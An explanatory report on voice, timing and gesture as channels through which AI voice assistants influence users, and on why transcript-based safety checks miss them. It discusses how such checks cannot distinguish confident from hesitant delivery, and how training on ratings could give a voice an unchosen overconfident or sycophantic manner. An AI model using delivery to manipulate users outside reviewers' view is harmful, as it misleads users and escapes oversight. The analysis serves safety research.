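# Voice, timing, gesture and distance as unmonitored channels of AI influence

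## What speech and movement carry that a transcript loses

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems now talk to people aloud. Some also show a face on a screen, and some move through rooms as robots. These systems can affect people through their words and through *delivery*, which means everything about how someone speaks or enacts a message except the words themselves. Delivery includes tone of voice, a pause before an answer, a glance, a nod and the distance at which a robot stops. A transcript records the words but omits most of the delivery, so people who read transcripts to look for harmful influence can miss influence that comes from delivery. How much that matters depends on how strongly delivery affects people and whether other checks cover it.

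More than 150 million people a week speak to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, through its Voice or Dictation features, according to *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), OpenAI's July announcement of a new family of voice models. Voice answers aloud, but Dictation only types out what the user says, so fewer people than that hear a synthetic voice. Outside developers can use the same models for tasks such as taking restaurant reservations by phone, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), published in September. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI向开发者开放GPT-Live-1.1语音模型* (2026) that a newer version, GPT-Live-1.1, became available to developers in November.

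### The channels

The study of these signals took shape in the 1950s at the US State Department's Foreign Service Institute. The linguist George Trager worked there on paralanguage, while Edward T. Hall was developing proxemics and Ray Birdwhistell was developing kinesics, the study of body movement.

*Paralanguage* covers the properties of speech other than the words, such as pitch, loudness, pace and voice quality. A person who says "fine" in a clipped, flat voice usually means things are not fine. *Prosody* is the part of paralanguage that unfolds over an utterance, namely its intonation, stress and rhythm.

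Timing concerns when people speak and when they stay silent. If a friend asks whether you like her haircut and you wait two seconds before saying yes, she will take the pause to mean no. Timing also includes *backchannels*, short signals such as "mhmm" or a nod that people give to show they are listening while someone else speaks.

Gaze and gesture can point to something, stress what is said or contradict it. A shop assistant might say that both kettles are good while looking at the more expensive one. *Proxemics* is the study of how people use space and how far they keep from others. A guard's "Can I help you?" is an offer of help from across a lobby but a warning from half a metre away. Touch, which belongs with distance, can also accompany speech, as when a nurse lays a hand on a patient's arm while asking him to keep still. Besides words, a voice assistant has only paralanguage and timing.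 Avatars add gaze and gesture, and robots can add distance and touch.

Voice, timing, gesture and distance don't form a code with fixed meanings. *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* (Patterson, Fridlund and Crivelli, 2023) lists two related beliefs among the field's persistent errors. One is that people communicate through a decodable body language, and the other is that they have a stable personal space. A shop assistant who looks at the more expensive kettle, for example, may do so because it is by the window rather than to recommend it.

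### The 93 percent figure

The popular claim that 93 percent of communication is nonverbal, which would make a transcript close to worthless, comes from two experiments that were far too narrow to support it. The psychologist Albert Mehrabian published them with colleagues in 1967.

In the experiment with Morton Wiener, two speakers recorded nine single words, each in a liking, a neutral and a disliking tone. *How Much Social Meaning Is Nonverbal?* lists "honey", "thanks" and "dear" as positive, "maybe", "really" and "oh" as neutral, and "don't", "brute" and "terrible" as negative. Listeners then rated the speaker's attitude towards an imagined hearer. A third of them were told to attend only to the meaning of the word, a third only to the tone, and a third to everything. Listeners who attended to everything went mainly by tone, while those told to attend to meaning went mainly by the word,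 which shows how much the result depended on the task.

The experiment with Susan Ferris used one word, "maybe", in three tones, paired with photographs of faces. The face affected judgements about 1.5 times as much as the tone did, as *The semiotics of the message and the messenger* reports. Dori-Hacohen (2024), in *93% of all misinformation is nonverbal*, traces the famous formula to the last paragraph of the Ferris paper, which joins the two sets of results into one weighted sum:

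Total liking = 0.07 × verbal liking + 0.38 × vocal liking + 0.55 × facial liking

Neither experiment compared words, voice and face at the same time, as Lapakko (2007) points out in *Communication is 93% Nonverbal*. A more basic problem with the weights is that how much a channel seems to explain depends on how much the experimenter lets it vary, and in the Ferris experiment the word never varied. If the speakers had said something affectionate in some recordings and something hostile in others, the words would have counted for much more. The sample was also very small, though secondary accounts disagree on its size. Lapakko gives 37 female psychology students, while the textbook chapter *Nonverbal Communication* gives 17 women.

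Mehrabian does not defend the popular reading. Mehrabian, in *Silent Messages*, restricts the equation to people who are talking about their feelings or attitudes. In a letter that Lapakko quotes, he asks how the words could make up only 7 percent of a message about which drawer an eraser is in. Such corrections have not travelled far. Lapakko examined 79 websites that carried the numbers, and 75 of them passed the figures on without question. (He had searched for pages with the claim, so the count measures how uncritically people repeat it and not how many believe it.)

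The supposedly cautious claim that 60 to 65 percent of meaning is nonverbal has even weaker support. Dori-Hacohen traced it through three generations of textbooks to a 1970 remark by Birdwhistell, who called it a "guess" in "pseudostatistics" and may have been joking. Birdwhistell thought that speech and movement work together and that nobody could sensibly divide meaning between them.

The introduction to *Nonverbal Auditory Cues Allow Relationship Quality to be Inferred During Conversations* lists methodological and statistical objections to Mehrabian's claim, but still holds that nonverbal cues supply a great deal of information in conversation. The evidence does not support assigning delivery a fixed share of what a conversation communicates. A more useful quantity is the *delivery effect*, the difference in a listener's belief or behaviour when delivery changes and the words stay the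 same. This effect varies from sentence to sentence and can be large or absent.

### Three ways to build a voice system

How much of the delivery a reviewer can access depends on the system's design. OpenAI describes, in order, the three designs that ChatGPT's voice feature has gone through.

The original ChatGPT Voice was a *cascaded voice system*, a chain of models. A speech-to-text model transcribed what the user said, a large language model wrote a reply, and a text-to-speech model read it aloud. In this design, the full reply exists as text before any of it is spoken. The text-to-speech model sets the tone and pace. Older pipelines used a cruder method to decide when to reply, treating the user's turn as over after roughly 300 milliseconds of silence, according to *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The language model receives no information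 about how the user sounded, which the OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026) consider a drawback in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*. Of the three designs, this one is the most convenient for a reviewer. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (2025), a paper on testing spoken dialogue systems, describes cascaded pipelines as "transparent and modular". A reviewer can read the exact text the voice was made from, stop it before playback, or run it through the speech model again to hear the result.

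ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode replaced the chain with a turn-based *speech-to-speech model*, a single model that takes in audio and produces audio. A separate detector still waits for silence and then lets the model begin. Many speech-to-speech models handle sound as a sequence of tokens, the small units that a language model predicts one after another. Lu and colleagues give the figures for Mimi, the audio encoder behind an openly documented system called Moshi. Mimi cuts each second of speech into 12.5 frames and turns each frame into eight tokens. One of the eight behaves roughly like text, and the other seven carry acoustic detail. Ten seconds of speech thus become 1,000 tokens, of which about 875 encode something other than the words. (To read that as 87.5 percent of the meaning would be to repeat the mistake about Mehrabian, since much of the detail merely makes one voice sound different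 from another.)

An end-to-end speech model produces words and tone in the same computation. Whether it also produces text along the way depends on the design. Moshi generates a stream of text ahead of the corresponding audio tokens, while other models generate little text, so someone has to transcribe their speech afterwards. A reviewer can listen to the recording or read the transcript, but the transcript may now be a product of the speech instead of its source. *The Model Hears You* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes end-to-end systems as harder to audit and constrain than modular ones.

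GPT-Live, the current design, is *full-duplex*, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. Many times per second, it chooses whether to speak, listen, pause, interrupt or call a tool. It produces backchannels such as "mhmm" while the user talks. When a question needs a search or longer reasoning, GPT-Live passes it to a text model in the background and then speaks the result. Other full-duplex systems use a separate module to decide when to speak, as Lu and colleagues explain. An engineer can log and test that module on its own. When the choice is part of the token sequence, as in Moshi, engineers have no such module to examine separately.

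GPT-Live's background model still works in text, and its voice model supplies transcripts and response text. Developers shape the voice model's tone, pace and style through the system prompt, a set of standing written instructions. A reviewer can read that prompt to see what the developer asked for, but the prompt doesn't show how the voice sounded.

Uberti and Malkani describe a server that constructs the conversation record, using partial transcripts and timing signals to work out who has the floor. The text, timing and speaker of the newest message can change until one party has held the floor for long enough. A brief "mm hmm" from the assistant while the user is talking may not become a message. This is sensible for a readable chat history, but it can leave out some of the assistant's responses. If a user explains why she means to stop taking her tablets and the assistant murmurs "mhmm"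 at each reason, the finished record could show only her speaking. Parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure still work on turns derived in this way, although OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) also describes checks that run during the conversation.

### One sentence, two deliveries

Suppose a user asks a voice assistant about two medicines and it answers, "It is safe to take these together." The transcript is the same whether the voice keeps an even pace and falls in pitch on the last word, as people do when they are sure, or slows down, pauses after "safe" and rises at the end.

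Suppose the same words, *w*, are spoken with a confident delivery, *d*₁, and a hesitant one, *d*₂. Transcription maps both (*w*, *d*₁) and (*w*, *d*₂) to *w*. A check that reads only the transcript is a function *g* of the words, so it gives both versions the same score, *g*(*w*). This is true whether *g* is a list of banned phrases, a careful pharmacist or the most capable language model, because transcription has already removed the information about delivery. If the check involves some randomness, both versions have the same probability of receiving any given score.

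The argument does not establish whether the two deliveries affect the user differently, which experiments on vocal confidence would have to test. If they do, the check will make errors that no choice of threshold can fix. The confident version is presumably more dangerous when the medicines clash, while the hesitant one may lead her to skip a dose she needs when they are harmless together.

In practice, a transcript preserves a little of how the words were spoken. A transcriber may end a hesitant answer with a question mark. If the user asks "Are you sure?", a reader can guess that the AI sounded hesitant. A user who believes a confident voice is more likely to say thanks and hang up, which gives the reader less evidence of how the AI sounded.

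A transcript would lose less if it also included the length of each pause and a label for the apparent emotion or certainty of the voice. The two versions would then differ on the page, and a check could score them differently. Pauses are easier to include, since a system like GPT-Live already tracks timing to assemble its messages. Labels are less dependable because a person or a program has to infer them. In one test, He and colleagues played 174 clips of actors speaking emotionally neutral sentences in a happy or an angry voice to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. When the model gave an answer, it recognised happiness 84.6 percent of the time and anger 48.3 percent. Newer models may well do better. Even perfect labels would only reduce the problem, since a warm voice and a cold one would look the same in the transcript if both were labelled "confident".

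Working from a transcript also has an advantage, because a model that hears a speaker may be swayed by the voice. In a test by He and colleagues, 43 synthetic voices spoke the same sentence, "I consider myself a great construction worker", and GPT-4o was asked whether to promote the speaker. It recommended promotion for 65 percent of the male voices and 34.8 percent of the female ones, which works out at 13 of 20 and 8 of 23. Google's Gemini came out nearly even, the open model Qwen leaned towards the women, and some variations of the scenario showed little bias or none, so the size of the gap means little. But identical words did get different treatment, and they note that a cascaded system would have removed the voice as a source of variation. The experiment concerned users' voices, not an assistant's. Still, an automated judge, meaning a model that grades another system's output, could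 be similarly uneven once it listens to recordings. It could tell the two answers about the medicines apart, but it might also mark down an accent.

### Influence and manipulation

Delivery can affect people without wronging them. *Influence* is the broad term for any change in what a person believes, feels or does that comes from someone or something else. *Persuasion* changes an opinion. *Compliance* means doing what a speaker or robot asks or suggests, whether or not one's opinion changes. A patient who takes a tablet because a voice convinced him that he needs it has been persuaded. If he still doubts that he needs it but takes it because refusing a care robot at his bedside feels awkward, he has complied without being persuaded. An experiment that only counted the tablets taken could not distinguish the two cases.

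*Manipulation* is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement rather than informing it. A confident tone can inform or manipulate. If a system sounds sure when its answer has good support and hesitant when it does not, a user exercises good judgement when she lets the tone affect how far she relies on the answer. If a developer has asked for the same assured tone in every answer, the tone doesn't indicate reliability, but the user may still trust it as she would a pharmacist's, in which case it exploits a habit that serves her well with people.

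Manipulation, as defined here, does not require anyone to intend to get round the listener's judgement. A voice could acquire an overconfident manner in training without anyone wanting it to, and the user would be no better informed than if someone had intended it. Intention matters a great deal for blame but less for deciding what to look for, and neither intention nor the grounds for an answer can be heard in a recording. A comparison of the two deliveries could measure how much more often people take the medicines after the confident one. Calling the difference manipulation would also require knowing how good the system's grounds were, and whether listeners would still have trusted the tone had they known that it never changed.

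## Where an AI system's manner of speaking comes from

An AI system's manner of speaking comes partly from deliberate choices, such as which actor to record, and partly from training, which can shape tone in ways nobody chose. A company that casts a trustworthy-sounding actor does so knowingly, but one that trains a model on listeners' ratings might end up with a trustworthy-sounding voice without intending to.

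### Actors and recordings

The simplest way to give a system a voice is to hire an actor. OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) describes the search for the first five voices. More than 400 actors applied in under a week and auditioned by recording scripted ChatGPT answers. The criteria included an approachable voice that "inspires trust" and a warm, "confidence-inspiring" one. An audiobook producer might use the same criteria, and users do benefit from a voice that is easy to listen to. But the trust such a voice inspires doesn't depend on whether a particular answer is right. OpenAI presumably gains either way, since people are more likely to use a product whose voice they like.

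A speech model can also pick up habits of speech, such as pace and intonation, from the many hours of recordings it learns from. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on a research voice model in *TASTE2*. They gave it the openings of unfinished sentences, spoken in eight different manners, and had it continue them. Three listeners rated the results from 1 to 5. The model kept up fast speech very well (4.87) and happy speech fairly well (3.80), but it did badly with anger (2.00). It took its fast pace from the opening, without any instruction to speak fast.

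Developers can also copy a particular speaker. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Gemini can now clone your voice and perform scripts like an actor* that Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS, a text-to-speech model Google released in September, can replicate an authorised voice from a 30-second sample. The business that picks the speaker gets the manner it wants, which may or may not benefit its customers.

### Written instructions

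A developer can also describe the manner of speaking in words. GPT-Live allows this in its system prompt, and Google's speech model can follow directions about accent, pacing and emotion. This option mainly serves the business deploying the model. OpenAI advertises it as a way for developers to fit the voice to their users, workflows and "goals". A meditation app might ask for a "warm" voice, which its users may well like, but a debt collector might ask for an "urgent" one, which people who owe money are unlikely to want.

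Models don't always follow such instructions. Chen and colleagues tested two versions of TASTE2 on 41 requests for a particular speed, volume or emotion. Fast speech scored 4.15 in one version and 3.53 in the other, while happy speech scored only 1.67 in both. Only one version could sound angry on request (3.33, against 1.33 for the other). Each emotion had only four test items, so small differences mean little. Commercial systems may do much better.

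### Training on ratings

An AI system's manner of speaking could most easily emerge unplanned through training on ratings. The *Step-Audio-EditX Technical Report* (2025) describes this kind of training for a model that generates and edits speech. The model produced 20 candidate clips for each prompt, and annotators rated every clip on a five-point scale for correctness, prosody and naturalness. The developers then paired high-scoring clips with low-scoring ones whose scores differed by more than three points. They used these pairs to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which clips people will prefer, and then adjusted the speaking model to produce clips that the reward model scores highly.

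In the standard version, which Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, outline, the reward model gives each clip a score *r*. The scores should predict how often raters prefer clip *a* to clip *b*:

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))))

The last step usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a paper about text models, uses β for how strongly training favours high scores. If the optimisation fully succeeds, each clip's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β*r*).

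Suppose a model reads a sentence warmly half the time and neutrally half the time, and raters prefer the warm reading 60 percent of the time. The scores of the two readings then differ by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The trained model reads the sentence warmly 60 percent of the time with β = 1, 88 percent with β = 5, and 98 percent with β = 10. A mild preference among raters can therefore make the model use the warm reading almost every time, with no change in the words.

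Some developers train how a system speaks while keeping its words the same. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) describes pairs of clips with identical text, in which the preferred clip is the one whose emotion is closer to that of a human recording.

However, much speech training does not reward a model for sounding likeable. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) notes that developers often rank clips by how accurately a speech recogniser can transcribe them, which rewards clear articulation, or by how closely they match a given speaker. The concern applies mainly where people, or models that imitate their judgements, rate how speech sounds.

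When people do rate the sound of speech, they seem to favour some of the signs of confidence. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (November 2026), listeners chose which of two synthetic agents they would rather talk to. They tended to choose faster speech, fewer pauses between clauses, more varied pitch and a steeper fall in pitch at the end. These features have much in common with the confident answer about the two medicines, but the resemblance is only suggestive, because a final fall also marks an ordinary statement and nobody trained a model on these choices.

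Asking raters to judge only the answer may not keep delivery out of the ratings. Broukhim and colleagues had 94 people rate pairs of answers to 100 prompts. Some read the answers and others heard a synthetic voice speak them. The two groups preferred the same answer for 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would give. Part of the disagreement must be noise, since even averages over nine raters were not perfectly reliable and agreement rose when one answer won clearly. Among people who heard the same clip, those who thought it sounded better also rated the answer higher, which is more direct evidence about delivery. Liking the answer could instead have made the audio seem better. But if good sound raises the ratings, a developer who asks only for good answers will also reward good delivery.

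### OpenAI's listening tests

To evaluate how pleasant GPT-Live is to talk to, OpenAI had people compare it with Advanced Voice Mode in matched conversations of five to ten minutes. The measures were overall preference, turn-taking, interruptions, conversational flow and how natural the interaction felt. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that people preferred GPT-Live-1 75.7 percent of the time and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini 69.2 percent of the time. These large margins are good evidence that the new models are nicer to talk to than the old one. They don't show how GPT-Live compares with other companies' products, because OpenAI tested it only against its own predecessor.

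OpenAI's list of measures does not include whether people believed GPT-Live more readily, followed its advice more often or trusted it when it was wrong. A ten-minute conversation also can't show whether someone becomes attached to a voice over several months. OpenAI tests separately, in its safety evaluations, for *emotional reliance*, meaning dependence on an AI system for comfort or company to a degree that may harm the user. It has also announced longer-term monitoring. Separate tests can't show whether the features that make GPT-Live pleasant also make people rely on it. To find out, researchers would have to vary the delivery and measure how pleasant the same users find GPT-Live and how much they rely on it.

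It isn't clear whether ratings like these helped to train GPT-Live. The system card says the training data include material from users and human trainers, but it doesn't explain how the models acquired their manner of speaking. Even if OpenAI used the ratings only for evaluation, the ratings could affect which manner of speaking it releases. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* treats picking the highest-scoring of *N* answers as another way of applying pressure towards high scores, and the pressure grows with *N*. A company that builds several candidate voices and releases the one listeners like best is doing something similar.

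### A manner that nobody chose

This process could produce a persuasive or attachment-forming voice by accident. Suppose raters slightly prefer a voice that sounds warm and confident. The reward model learns that preference, and training makes the system habitually speak that way. If warmth and confidence also make people more trusting or more attached, the product will have those effects too, even though the raters were only choosing whom they would rather talk to and the developers only wanted a pleasant product.

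This is an inference, because nobody appears to have trained a voice model on listeners' ratings and then measured whether it became more persuasive or whether people became more attached to it. The nearest parallel is sycophancy in text models, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that training on short-term approval rewards affirmation, and it cites OpenAI's withdrawal of updates that had made its models too flattering, an effect OpenAI presumably did not intend.

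However, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences and found that the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Raters of speech might likewise reward warmth in a conversation about a bereavement but not in one about a train timetable. A confident tone is harder to rate this way, because raters need to know whether the answer is right to tell whether the confidence is justified.

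An accidental manner of this kind may not benefit anyone. The business may gain if users stay longer, but an overconfident tone that leads a customer to take the wrong medicine is bad for both the business and the customer. A reviewer would also find no instruction for it in the system prompt.

### Adapting to the user's tone

Developers also want voice systems to respond to how the user sounds. Chen and colleagues distinguish this from following a style instruction, because the system has to choose a manner of speaking when the user has not named one. They did not test this ability in TASTE2.

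In *ParaS2S*, Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to adapt its replies to the user's tone of voice. Their test uses sentences that call for different replies in different tones. If a user says happily that the city plans to build a mall near her house, the model should share her excitement. If she says it angrily, it should sympathise and ask what worries her. Most existing models replied in much the same way to both. OpenAI had said in 2024 that GPT-4o adapts to tone, but a version of it scored only 3.40 out of 5, against 3.18 for a cascaded system that ignored how the user sounded.

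To improve on this, Yang and colleagues built an automated judge that turned the speech into a transcript and descriptions of the voices, which a text model scored. The judge was too slow for training, so they trained a faster reward model to imitate it. The speaking model, Kimi-Audio, produced eight replies to each prompt and learned to favour those that scored well. Its average score rose from 2.35 to 3.96 after it imitated example replies, and to 4.38 after training with the reward model. This kind of training can therefore change a speech model's manner of speaking as well as its words.

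ParaS2S also suggests what manner such a reward may favour. When four speech generators spoke the same replies, human experts gave them average scores ranging from 3.97 to 4.47, and the automated judge ranked them in the same order. Yang and colleagues observe that the judge's tone-describing component tended to label the two lowest-scoring generators calm, neutral or flat, tones they regard as less empathetic. The generators also differed in general quality, so warmth can't explain the whole gap. But a model trained on such scores might learn to avoid a flat voice, even when a user with a legal question would prefer one.

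A model may need little new training to adapt its replies to a speaker's voice. *ParaBridge* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-Omni-thinking, an open model, often recognised a child's voice or a frightened tone but ignored it when replying. In a safety test, the model took account of such cues 14.6 percent of the time. A short written reminder to attend to how the speaker sounds raised this to 29.0 percent. Training the model to answer without the reminder as it would have answered with it raised the figure to 40.3 percent.

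The training examples all involved children, either speaking or audible in the background, yet scores on a separate empathy test also rose, from 3.27 to 3.92 out of 5. Wang and colleagues welcome this useful result, which also shows that training for one purpose can change how a model responds in quite different conversations. Both tests mainly measure the content of the model's replies, so they are weaker evidence about its tone of voice.

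Adaptation most obviously benefits the user, particularly a child asking how to use a kitchen knife. It can also benefit a business, since a caller who feels understood may be less likely to hang up or cancel. But adaptation makes transcripts harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues deliberately chose sentences whose wording gives no clue to the speaker's feelings. In a transcript of the angry version, a reviewer would see a neutral remark about a mall followed by an apology for the user's distress.

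### Controls for the user

Users could also choose how an assistant speaks. In July, *Gemini could finally let you choose how friendly it sounds* (Pal, 2026) reported that Google was testing controls for the energy, warmth, formality and speed of Gemini's voice. In November, *Gemini could soon let you create your own custom voice from scratch* (Keverenge and AssembleDebug, 2026) reported that users still did not have these controls. Keverenge and AssembleDebug had also found unreleased code for a different feature, which would let people describe the voice they want in their own words, though Google may never release it. Developers can already create voices from written descriptions with Google's speech model, so for now they have finer control than users over how an assistant sounds.

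This route gives the user the most say. The problem with ratings remains, because someone adjusting a warmth slider will probably choose what she finds pleasant, much as a rater does. But she knows she chose the warmth, and she can turn it down if she finds herself agreeing with the voice too easily.

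## Tone, pitch, loudness and pace

Most evidence on how vocal delivery affects listeners' opinions comes from experiments with human speakers. Delivery can affect opinions by making the speaker seem sure or unsure, by conveying an emotion, or by leading listeners to think more or less about the argument. These effects are small in the larger experiments, and a way of speaking that makes a good argument more persuasive may not help a bad one. One small experiment with synthetic voices found much larger effects, but its design makes them hard to interpret.

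### What listeners hear in a voice

People who feel sure of what they are saying tend to speak louder and faster, and to lower their pitch at the end of a sentence. Guyer, Briñol and colleagues (2021) review the evidence in *Paralinguistic Features Communicated through Voice can Affect Appraisals of Confidence* and show that listeners judge confidence by the same signs. Several research groups have found this link between voice and perceived confidence, making it the best-replicated result in the area.

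Vocal cues can help listeners judge whether an answer is right. In an experiment by Brennan and Williams, people answered trivia questions aloud, and their wrong answers ended with rising intonation twice as often as with falling intonation. Falling pitch is therefore some evidence that a speaker is right, but not if a synthetic voice ends every answer that way.

Pitch depends on how fast the vocal folds vibrate, measured in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. Listeners usually hear a lower voice as more confident. But Guyer, Briñol and colleagues point out that people are unlikely to take a deep voice as a sign of confidence if they think the speaker has a cold, or a squeaky voice as a sign of doubt if they think she has just inhaled helium.

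Listeners also recognise emotion in a voice, even in languages they don't speak. Pell and colleagues found that people who spoke only Spanish could identify emotions in recordings of English, German and Arabic speakers, although people generally do better with speakers from their own group. Emotion in a voice can affect listeners' judgement because they treat it as evidence of what the speaker really feels. That is reasonable when a friend gasps at the price of a sofa, because a gasp is hard to fake. It is less reasonable with a speech model, because its developer can instruct it to sound delighted about any sofa.

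### How much the listener thinks

Whether a confident voice changes a listener's mind may depend on how carefully they are listening. The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed a theory of this in the 1980s, the *elaboration likelihood model*. *Elaboration* means thinking carefully about the content of a message, and how much people do this depends on whether they want to and whether they can.

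Suppose a voice assistant gives a woman three reasons to change her energy supplier and sounds confident about all of them. If she is busy cooking and barely listening, she may assume the assistant is right because it sounds confident. The theory's term for a voice used this way is a *peripheral cue*. If she is half listening, the confident voice may persuade her to pay attention to the reasons. She will then notice whether they are any good, so the voice can make a strong case more persuasive and a weak one less so. If she is already listening closely, the voice can still bias her thoughts, perhaps by making an ambiguous reason seem favourable, or make her surer of thoughts she already has.

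A speaker's voice can also be part of the evidence for a claim. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues played people a recording about a training course, in either a confident or an unconfident voice. The confident voice made people like the course more when it taught public speaking, but made no difference when it taught photography. This makes sense because a confident speaker is some evidence that a public-speaking course works, but not that a photography course does. The researchers found this pattern first with Canadians listening in English and then with native Spanish speakers.

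In *Speech Rate, Intonation, and Pitch*, Guyer, Fabrigar and Vaughan-Johnston (2019) tested how a speaker's voice affects attentive and distracted listeners. Their first experiment, with 394 people, varied the speed and intonation of a recording, and later work in the same series varied its pitch. In the pitch experiment, some listeners had to remember an eight-digit number while they listened, and the researchers told them that nobody was likely to read their answers. Others listened without distractions and had been made to feel personally responsible for their judgement. The lower voice sounded more confident to both groups and gave both more favourable attitudes. But only the attentive listeners had more favourable thoughts about the topic, which suggests that the distracted listeners inferred that the speaker was right directly from how confident she sounded.

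The difference could affect how long the influence lasts. In other research on persuasion, opinions that people form through careful thought last longer, resist counterarguments better and predict behaviour better than opinions based on a cue. Guyer, Briñol and colleagues note that researchers still need to test whether this holds for opinions that a voice has changed.

The theory allows a confident voice to increase persuasion, reduce it or leave it unchanged, so almost any result can be made to fit afterwards. A result supports the theory only if the researchers state their prediction beforehand and control how much listeners think. Guyer, Fabrigar and Vaughan-Johnston met the second condition by distracting some listeners and not others.

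### Persuading with the same words

The experiments on pitch used software to alter one property of a voice. Van Zant and Berger (2019), in *How the Voice Persuades*, instead studied what happens when ordinary people try to persuade with their voices. Speakers read a text aloud twice, once as they normally would and once to persuade a future listener. They could not change the words, and those who persuaded someone had a chance of winning a $50 gift card. Each listener then heard one recording, without knowing there was another version.

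| Speakers | Listeners | Outcome | Normal reading | Persuasive reading | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 713 | Attitude to a television, 1–7 | 5.01 | 5.17 | *d* = 0.15 |
| 49 | 1,104 | Attitude to a television, 1–7 | 4.78 | 4.98 | *d* = 0.18 |
| 45 | 1,086 | Attitude to a task, 1–7 | 4.51 | 4.86 | *d* = 0.28 |
| 2 | 1,313 | Choosing the recommended task | 76% | 81% | 5 points |

Here *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.15 means that a random listener to the persuasive reading would like the television more than a random listener to the normal reading about 54 percent of the time, and a *d* of 0.28 means about 58 percent. These effects are small, since chance would give 50 percent. But if a system talks to millions of people, even a five-point change in what they choose would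 affect many decisions.

Only the experiment with 1,313 listeners measured a choice. People heard a recommendation for a task that involved guessing emotions from faces, then chose whether to spend the rest of the study on that task or a similar one with body postures, so their choice had a real but trivial consequence. Van Zant and Berger registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes the result more credible. But they used only two speakers, chosen because their loudness changed in a typical way while other features of their voices changed little, and they acknowledge that these two may have been unusually persuasive.

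The three experiments on attitudes used many more speakers and got consistent results, so the basic effect has been replicated, although by the same team and partly with the same speakers. The 49 speakers in the second experiment included all 24 from the first.

Van Zant and Berger tested whether a persuasive tone works only because people fail to notice it. In the first experiment, half the listeners read a notice that the manufacturer had paid the reviewer. In the second, some speakers first admitted that they wanted to convince the listener to buy the television. The warnings made people like the television less, by 0.18 and 0.38 points respectively, but the persuasive reading had about as much effect with a warning as without one. The experiments could have missed a small difference, because effects of this size are hard to compare even with a thousand listeners.

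Listeners in the other two experiments rated how obvious it was that the speaker was trying to persuade them. On a seven-point scale, the persuasive reading raised the average from 4.18 to 4.56 in the experiment on attitudes and from 3.78 to 4.25 in the one on choice. Listeners did notice, at least to some extent, and the tone still worked. But these averages are near the middle of the scale, so many listeners were presumably unsure, and they don't show that the people who noticed were the ones who changed their minds. The evidence supports the modest conclusion that a persuasive tone does not need to go unnoticed to work, which is relevant to legal tests that ask whether a person was aware of an influence.

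Noticing doesn't protect people, apparently because the persuasive speakers sounded more confident without sounding less sincere. In the choice experiment, their sincerity ratings rose from 5.10 to 5.61. Listeners seem to have reasoned that someone who sounded so sure must really like the task, so it was probably worth doing. The speakers also seemed more likeable and more knowledgeable, but neither impression explained the choices once confidence was taken into account. This explanation rests on statistical associations between answers people gave in the same session, so it is less certain than the finding that the readings differed in effect.

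The same reasoning is hard to apply to an AI system. A person who praises a task has usually tried it and formed an opinion, but a voice assistant that recommends a kettle has never used one. Listeners may still hear conviction in its voice and infer an experience it hasn't had, or they may not, in which case the effect could be weaker than with a human speaker. The experiments used only human voices, so they don't show which is true.

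Van Zant and Berger measured seven features of the recordings from the three attitude experiments to find out what the persuasive speakers did differently. When speakers tried to persuade, they spoke louder, at a higher pitch and slightly faster, and they varied their loudness more. Only loudness and variation in loudness predicted listeners' attitudes. Another 44 speakers, recorded with microphones clipped to their shirts so that they all spoke from a similar distance, also became louder and varied their loudness more. The rise in loudness was about one decibel, which a user could cancel by turning down the volume on her phone. The variation would remain, because it stresses some words more than others.

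These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that a low pitch persuades. People who were trying to persuade raised their pitch, and this neither helped nor hurt them. This may be partly because people's pitch tends to rise when they speak louder, and the loudness makes them sound more confident while the higher pitch makes them sound less so. Software can lower pitch without changing loudness, so an engineer designing a synthetic voice may be able to produce combinations of cues that untrained speakers rarely use.

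### Falling intonation and weak arguments

A confident voice could help listeners if it got them to pay attention to the reasons. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Falling Vocal Intonation Signals Speaker Confidence and Conditionally Boosts Persuasion*, tested this with people who had no particular reason to concentrate on what they heard or to ignore it. They used software to raise or lower the pitch of the last word in some sentences of a recording, changing only 4.4 percent of the words in the first experiment.

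People heard either strong or weak arguments for a tax on junk food. In the strong version, the speaker cited an Oxford professor and said the tax would pay for several health programmes. In the weak version, the speaker relied on sources such as an unnamed college student and said the tax would partly fund programmes for a small number of people. The table shows how much more favourable people's attitudes were, on a seven-point scale, after falling than after rising intonation.

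| Listeners | Sentences altered | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 277 students in Spain | about half | +0.38 | −0.24 |
| 321 students in Canada | about half | +0.38 | −0.47 |
| 228 online workers in Britain | 75% | +0.40 | −0.36 |
| 219 online workers in Britain | 25% | +0.19 | +0.47 |

In all three experiments, speakers with falling intonation sounded more confident. But in the two student experiments, falling intonation had no overall effect on attitudes, because it tended to help strong arguments and hurt weak ones. Among the Canadian students, strong arguments did better than weak ones by 1.57 points with falling intonation and by 0.71 with rising intonation. More of the thoughts of those who heard the falling version were also relevant to the proposal (75.8 percent against 66.5 percent). The confident voice seems to have made listeners better at telling strong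 arguments from weak ones.

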